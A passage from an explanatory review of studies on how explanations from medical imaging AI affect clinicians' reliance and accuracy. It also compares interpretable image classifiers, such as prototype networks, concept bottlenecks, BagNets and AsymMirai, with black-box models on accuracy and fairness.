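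A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find that explanations improved accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles they identified correctly, rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. On 16 images, that amounts to roughly half an additional correct diagnosis per dermatologist.

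Individual results also varied a lot around the average. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them saw the images first with plain predictions and then with explanations, so some of the gain may come from seeing the images twice. Varying the order could have ruled this out. Eye tracking showed that dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the system, which suggests extra effort but doesn't show that the effort led to the right answer.

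### Ignoring good advice

The clinicians in Jabbour's study trusted a bad model too much, but other studies find that doctors more often make the mistake of dismissing a good one.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same trial. In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

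Gaube and colleagues found that rejecting correct advice did more harm than following wrong advice, and that readers tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced these rejections and improved accuracy, mostly on difficult scans that showed bleeding, but did not make reading significantly faster.

The finding about harm depends partly on how often the AI was right. Of the 50 scans, about 40 came with right advice and 10 with wrong advice. A reader who rejected a quarter of the right advice and accepted half of the wrong advice would make 10 errors from under-reliance and 5 from over-reliance, despite being much worse at spotting wrong advice than at recognizing right advice. Hospitals mostly buy models that are right more often than wrong, so under-reliance could easily cause more errors in practice too, even if doctors are bad at catching a model's mistakes.

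Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. With that improvement, a clinician who is right 80% of the time unaided would be right about 88% of the time. But the 1.84 figure leaves out cases where the advice was wrong and combines the effect of the prediction with that of the annotations, so it does not measure what explanations add.

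*Calibrating Reliance* reports a similar imbalance among more than 300 medical professionals working on six kinds of diagnosis, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and endoscopy. They made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on average. Appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and ignoring good advice was more common than following bad advice. Making their own diagnosis first could explain some of the ignored advice, since people may be reluctant to give up an answer they have just committed to.

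An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive would help these readers and harm Jabbour's.

### Explanations in words

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which most doctors will find easier to read than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists typed in diagnoses for 20 cases from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from OpenAI's GPT-4. Newer models had long overtaken GPT-4 by the time the study appeared.

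The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which radiologists adopted GPT-4's diagnosis when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong advice followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
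| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning also did significantly better than those who saw a diagnosis alone, by 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. The last column doesn't support this, since radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as without it. (These figures are rough, because each kind of output was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones.)

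Part of the gain may have come from GPT-4 giving better answers when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect: radiologists got 94.0% right with it, 89.6% with a diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the ranked list. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could miss a real benefit. The study is good evidence that step-by-step output as a whole, including any improvement in GPT-4's answers, helps radiologists, but weaker evidence that reading the reasoning helps them.

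Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared written explanations with heat maps directly. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. For each participant, the AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

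| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Each format that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. People with written explanations did better overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, they would do worse than people with no AI once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time.

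The 153 primary care physicians in the study had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. They got 11.5% right unaided and about 33% with AI. Wrong advice hardly affected their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical experience protected them. In support of this, medical students given the same task were more likely than physicians to be right only when the AI was right. But the physicians had very little accuracy to lose, since they got only 11.5% right unaided, so they may have followed a lot of wrong advice without their scores dropping much.

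Text explanations helped physicians the least of any format, with a gain of 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a prediction without an explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Text did make physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49 between the two, compared with 0.08 without AI.

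Among physicians who saw text, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came before rather than after their own. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer. But the order made no difference to final accuracy, and the professionals in *Calibrating Reliance* committed first and then ignored much of the good advice.

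In the same experiments, AI assistance also reduced racial bias, though not because of the explanations. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points among lay people, who used an AI trained to perform equally well on both, and from 4.5 to 2.7 among physicians. Xu and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study in which an AI that was only 47% accurate widened the gap among physicians.

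### Fifty-one small studies

Most reader studies are much smaller than these. Ud Din and colleagues searched for every study up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. They found 51, with a median of ten clinicians each. They rated 31 as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk, and automatically counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. The ratings add up to 52 rather than 51, so there is an error somewhere.

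For studies that measured an outcome directly, they counted how often explanations helped:

| Outcome | Studies | Helped | Mixed | No effect | Harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Automation bias | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second row is too favorable. The review cites the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive result, although nearly all of the increase came from the prediction. A count like this also gives a study of six clinicians the same weight as one of a hundred. The largest study in the review had 118 participants, so the review does not include Jabbour's experiment, which had nearly four times as many.

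The last row matters most for safety, and it rests on six studies. In one of them, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time even when that advice was deliberately wrong. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. The review also discusses a larger experiment that it had to exclude because people had designed the explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and heat maps did not make them less likely to follow wrong advice.

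The two positive studies had 10 and 16 participants. One showed clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed them similar cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because doctors have to compare alternatives, whereas they only have to look at a heat map.

That's plausible, but the evidence is thin. The strongest study they cite for example-based explanations used participants who were not experts. In the skin experiment, similar images increased lay people's losses when the AI was wrong. Those images all carried the diagnosis that the AI had predicted, so they only gave people more reasons to agree with it. Showing evidence on both sides may be what helps, and researchers could test that by giving one group of radiologists matching cases and another conflicting ones.

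Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation cannot replace such tests. When researchers checked how well 27 ophthalmologists understood six kinds of AI output, the doctors often understood less than they thought.

### What radiologists ask for

*Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees at one university's hospitals. All but three were interested in using machine learning at work. They mostly wanted it to manage their workflow, do routine and tedious diagnostic tasks, and flag urgent findings. Very few chose help with rare or difficult cases, although the annotations on brain scans had helped most with difficult ones.

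The clinicians most often wanted explanations so that they could have confidence and trust in the model. Explanations are fairly good at producing trust, whether or not the model is trustworthy. Many clinicians also wanted to check which features had determined the output, which is closer to what a doctor would need to reject a wrong answer.

Of the 46 respondents, 44 said they explain a diagnosis to colleagues by pointing to important features in the image, but a heat map does not label those features.

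## Image classifiers built to be interpretable

Doctors who explain a diagnosis by pointing to features in an image might find a classifier more useful if it works similarly. Some researchers therefore build networks whose final steps use things a doctor can look at, such as a stored example, a named clinical sign or a small piece of the image. Rudin expects that researchers can usually build such models without losing accuracy, but her best evidence comes from tabular data, and images are a harder test.

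### Comparing patches with stored examples

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known prototype network, and tested it on photographs of birds.

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of features. It also stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one position in a training photograph of that species, so software can show the part of the photograph it came from. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d to the list at every position in the new image, and turns the smallest distance into a similarity:

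similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6. The score for a species is a weighted sum of the similarities. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head had a similarity of 3.95 to a stored head of that species and 1.45 to a stored head of a Brewer's sparrow.

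Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six convolutional networks and compared each version with the ordinary network. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) adapted the design to mammograms in *IAIA-BL*. Their network classifies the edge of a breast mass as spiculated (spiky), indistinct or circumscribed (sharply defined), and uses this to predict whether the mass is cancer. They first tried ProtoPNet unchanged. It did well on validation images but often matched prototypes to tissue unrelated to the mass. On test images, only 51% of the most strongly matching pixels lay on the lesion. A network can therefore show its comparisons and still rely on irrelevant features.

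To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge in 30 images, and the training procedure penalized matches elsewhere. The share of matching pixels on the lesion rose to 94%, but the share on the marked part of the edge rose only from 24% to 41%.

The last step uses only the three edge scores:

malignancy = 6 × spiculated − 10 × indistinct − 16 × circumscribed

The network then rescales the result to a probability. Doctors usually find indistinct edges suspicious, and the formula does treat them as more worrying than circumscribed ones, even though the indistinct score has a minus sign. If the indistinct score rises by one and the circumscribed score falls by one, the total rises by 6. The formula has only three terms, but a radiologist could still misread it by looking at the minus sign alone.

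A common doubt about prototype networks is whether patches the network treats as similar are similar in a way a doctor would recognize. The distance d compares lists of unnamed features, so two masses could be close because of their brightness or grain, while the doctor assumes that the network matched their spikes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method for explaining the prototypes after training, although prototype networks were supposed to make such post hoc explanations unnecessary.

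A doctor can reject a match that looks wrong, and a developer can delete a bad prototype, but a match that looks right for the wrong reason would get through. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, that prototypes usually focus on repetitive concepts. The prototypes may therefore add fewer reasons than their number suggests.

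### Predicting named signs first

In a concept bottleneck model, the designers decide in advance what each feature means. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. A network first predicts ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second, much smaller model then predicts the grade from those ten numbers alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, she can correct that number and the model recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the model became substantially more accurate than a standard network.

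Even without corrections, the bottleneck model's typical error on the knee task was 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. The task suits the design unusually well because radiologists assign the grade from the same signs that make up the bottleneck. The model did worse than a standard network on photographs of 200 bird species, where its bottleneck consisted of 112 attributes such as wing color. Its best version got 19.9% wrong, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. Somebody also has to label the signs in the training images, which is expensive in medicine.

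A sign's score can carry information that the sign's name doesn't suggest. Suppose the network tends to give bone spurs a score of 0.9 on X-rays from a clinic with many severe cases, and 0.8 on similar X-rays from elsewhere. A doctor would read both as "bone spurs present", but the second model could use the difference to recognize the clinic. *DDxBasis* (Huang, McKay and Durr, 2026) mentions such leaks as a known weakness of concept bottlenecks. The risk seems greatest when developers train both models together, since training can then adjust the scores to improve the final answer.

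One remedy is to train the second model on the doctors' own labels for the signs, so that it can't learn what small differences between scores mean. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, this training gave an error of 0.435 grades for knees, still about as good as the standard network, but 24.0% for birds. Not all of the extra error comes from preventing leaks, because a second model trained this way also can't learn to correct for the first one's mistakes.

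### Adding up evidence from small patches

The third design makes the heat map part of the computation. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this design in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* to detect early diabetic retinopathy, whose first signs are tiny bulges and bleeds in the retina's blood vessels.

Their network, a sparse BagNet, divides a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels, one every 8 pixels. It gives each patch a number for how strongly it suggests disease, and then averages the numbers to get the score. The grid of numbers is the heat map. To keep most of it blank, training minimizes

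classification error + λ × Σ |evidence of each patch|

where a larger λ makes the map emptier and, beyond some point, the classifier less accurate.

CAM maps of ordinary networks also add up to the score, but a position on a CAM map can depend on pixels far outside its own square. In a BagNet, a patch's number depends only on the pixels in that patch, so if a BagNet's map highlights a patch, the evidence is inside it. Nobody can follow how the network turns those pixels into a number, but an ophthalmologist can look at the patch and see whether it contains a lesion.

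In test images, 94% of the regions with the most evidence contained a lesion that ophthalmologists had marked. For guided backpropagation applied to a black box, the figure was 66%. (Guided backpropagation is a weak rival, since it failed the scrambling test on photographs.)

The design suits diseases with small, separate lesions. It would probably do badly on an enlarged heart, which doctors recognize by its width relative to the chest. Djoumessi and colleagues say the maps may also explain advanced retinopathy poorly, because lesions can cover much of the retina.

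### Accuracy against matched black boxes

The most direct test of Rudin's claim in mammography started from Mirai, a black-box network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) gave Mirai mammograms in which one breast was an exact mirror image of the other. Mirai always predicted a low risk, even when both images showed a lesion that needed attention, so it depended heavily on differences between the breasts.

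They then built a simpler model, AsymMirai, which keeps Mirai's convolutional layers but replaces everything after them with a subtraction. It compares the features of the left and right breast at each position, finds the area with the largest difference in each of the two standard views, and averages the two differences. The doctor sees each area marked with a red box.

These are the AUROCs of the mammography and retinopathy models and their black-box counterparts:

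| Model | Task | Interpretable | Black box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAIA-BL | Type of edge of a breast mass | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| IAIA-BL | Whether the mass is cancer | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| AsymMirai | Breast cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AsymMirai | Breast cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Sparse BagNet | Early diabetic retinopathy | 0.904 | 0.935 |

The researchers describe most of these results as "comparable" or "similar", which is more favorable than the evidence supports. IAIA-BL's test sets had fewer than 80 masses, so differences in its results could be due to chance in either direction. Barnett and colleagues also excluded 620 of their 1,136 masses, mostly because the edge was obscured. Radiologists reached 0.91 on the cancer task. AsymMirai's losses are statistically significant. At its chosen threshold, the BagNet missed about 100 more of the 1,838 photographs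 showing disease than the black box did, and raised about 50 fewer false alarms.

On these figures, Rudin's proposed mandate would still allow a company to sell Mirai, because AsymMirai is less accurate.

Some of the black boxes' lead may come from shortcuts. Barnett and colleagues suspect that their black box could infer a patient's age from the density of the surrounding breast tissue. If shortcuts do contribute, the lead should shrink on images from other sources, and for retinopathy it did. Djoumessi and colleagues tested both networks on ten other collections, and the BagNet had the higher AUROC on four and the black box on six. The unweighted averages were 0.914 for the BagNet and 0.911 for the black box. But one of those collections has only five healthy photographs, and without it the black box leads by 0.01.

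An interpretable model can also provide information that a black box doesn't. For patients in whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue in successive examinations, its AUROC for predicting cancer within three years was 0.92, compared with 0.68 for all patients. This result may not hold up, because only five of the 549 patients in this group developed cancer.

### Ophthalmologists with and without the patches

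Djoumessi and colleagues also tested whether the BagNet helps doctors. Six ophthalmologists, three of them authors of the study, looked for retinopathy in sets of 60 photographs. They worked first without AI, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and finally with boxes added around the patches with the most evidence. The researchers chose the photographs so that the network classified 75% of them correctly.

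| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

Of the 17.5 percentage points gained, 14.7 came with the prediction alone. The boxes seem to have helped most with mild disease, but even there the difference they made was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

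The effect on speed is clearer. With boxes, the ophthalmologists were about a quarter faster than with the prediction alone. Practice may explain some of this, since the boxes came last, but the ophthalmologists were no faster in the second round than in the first. The boxes probably save time because the lesions are tiny and the doctor would otherwise have to search the whole retina.

When the network was wrong, neither form of help had a detectable effect on accuracy. This result is more encouraging than the large losses in Jabbour's experiment with biased models, but it is based on only 15 photographs per round. Three of the readers had also helped study the network's explanations, so they may have known better than most doctors when to ignore them.

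### Large pretrained encoders

Newer designs start from a foundation model instead of training a whole network. In November 2026, Huang and colleagues published a model built on DINOv3, an encoder trained only on everyday images, which they left unchanged. On top of it they trained 144 concepts, each with a presence g between 0 and 1. The score for a diagnosis is

score = b + Σ g × w

where b is a constant and w is the concept's weight for that diagnosis, which is never negative. They then group the concepts into four to six scales with two opposite ends, such as melanoma at one end and lesions that resemble it at the other. Grouping doesn't change the sum, so the scales account for the whole score apart from the constant. One to three of them usually supply most of the evidence for a decision.

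The table gives results in percent: AUROC for chest X-rays, and accuracy averaged over the classes for the others.

| | Skin lesions | Bone-marrow cells | Chest X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small ordinary classifier on DINOv3 | 76.4 | 70.1 | 79.2 |
| Prototype network on DINOv3 (PIP-Net) | 69.6 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| Concept bottleneck with concepts from text (LF-CBM) | 65.5 | 50.6 | 79.7 |
| DDxBasis | 86.1 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
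| Best published specialized models | 85.3 to 87.5 | 71.4 to 75.7 | 82.3 to 84.4 |

This is the best evidence so far that an interpretable image classifier need not be less accurate. On chest X-rays the specialized models still lead by 1.0 to 3.1 points, but they were pretrained on X-rays or used sharper images, so interpretability may not be the cause of the gap. The older designs did much worse. One concept model came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays, but between 35% and 79% of the evidence for its decisions came from a part of the model that no concept explains.

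*DINO-QPM* (2026), which puts a different interpretable classifier on DINOv2, also reports the highest accuracy in its comparison on two image collections. However, the ordinary classifier in that comparison scored lower than DINOv2's developers had reported, so the comparison may understate how accurate an ordinary classifier can be.

The interpretability of DDxBasis is debatable. Nobody chose the 144 concepts, and a vision-language model named the scales afterwards. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some scales match no known medical term and that clinicians have not yet checked the names in a blinded test. To that extent, DDxBasis has the same problem as DenseNet-121, whose final weighted sum is also easy to follow but adds up unnamed features.

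The scales did help remove a planted shortcut. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training images and 5% of the other lesions. One end of a single scale carried 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma. On test images with the dot on the wrong lesions, deleting that scale raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%. Doctors could do something similar with the asthma graph, although a green dot is much easier to recognize than most shortcuts.

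### Why a simple model might exist

Rudin's theoretical reason for optimism is that a large Rashomon set, meaning the models that perform nearly as well as the best one, probably contains a simple model. Suppose 50,000 of a million possible models are in this set, and 1,000 of the million are simple enough to read. If simple models are as likely to perform well as any others, about 50 of them should be in the set.

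Semenova, Chen and colleagues report in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) that the share of models that perform well is often large for tabular data in criminal justice, healthcare and lending. They show that noisier data tend to increase this share because of how people train models on such data. When an outcome is hard to predict, as re-arrest is, the extra detail in a complicated model does little to improve its predictions.

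For images, the weak step is the assumption that simple models are as likely to be good as others. A few rules about individual pixels would fail if a patient stood slightly to the left. According to *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), a practical sign of a large Rashomon set is that most machine-learning methods perform about the same. They did on the pneumonia data, but accuracy on the skin lesions in Huang and colleagues' comparison ranged from 65.5% to 86.1%, though the methods did not all use the same encoder.

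With prototype networks, concept bottlenecks and BagNets, developers have made the last steps of accurate image classifiers readable. But each of these models still contains a deep network that nobody can follow, so they are not examples of the simple models that the theory predicts, and they don't settle the question either.

### Unequal performance in a readable model

AsymMirai's last step is only a subtraction, but the model predicts cancer within three years less well for African American patients (AUROC 0.63) than for white patients (0.73). Mirai had a similar gap (0.69 and 0.77).

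Donnelly and colleagues attribute the gap to the convolutional layers that AsymMirai took from Mirai. African American patients supplied only 3.75% of the data used to train those layers, but 42% of the data in the new study. A doctor who fully understood the subtraction could not have predicted the gap from it. The researchers found the gap by comparing AUROCs between groups, the same method they would have used for a black box.

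Arguably, interpretability is meant to supplement such comparisons by helping to explain individual errors. The red boxes showed that some false alarms came from poor positioning or from an implant visible on only one side. A hospital could look for mistakes like these in each group of patients. But a doctor could not tell from a box in a sensible place that the features inside it are less informative for Black women.

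Donnelly and colleagues suggest retraining on more diverse data. *Mammo-FM* (Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) has since combined AsymMirai's design with a new encoder pretrained on 821,326 mammograms from four US institutions. About 8% of patients were Black in the two largest collections, which supplied 83% of all patients.
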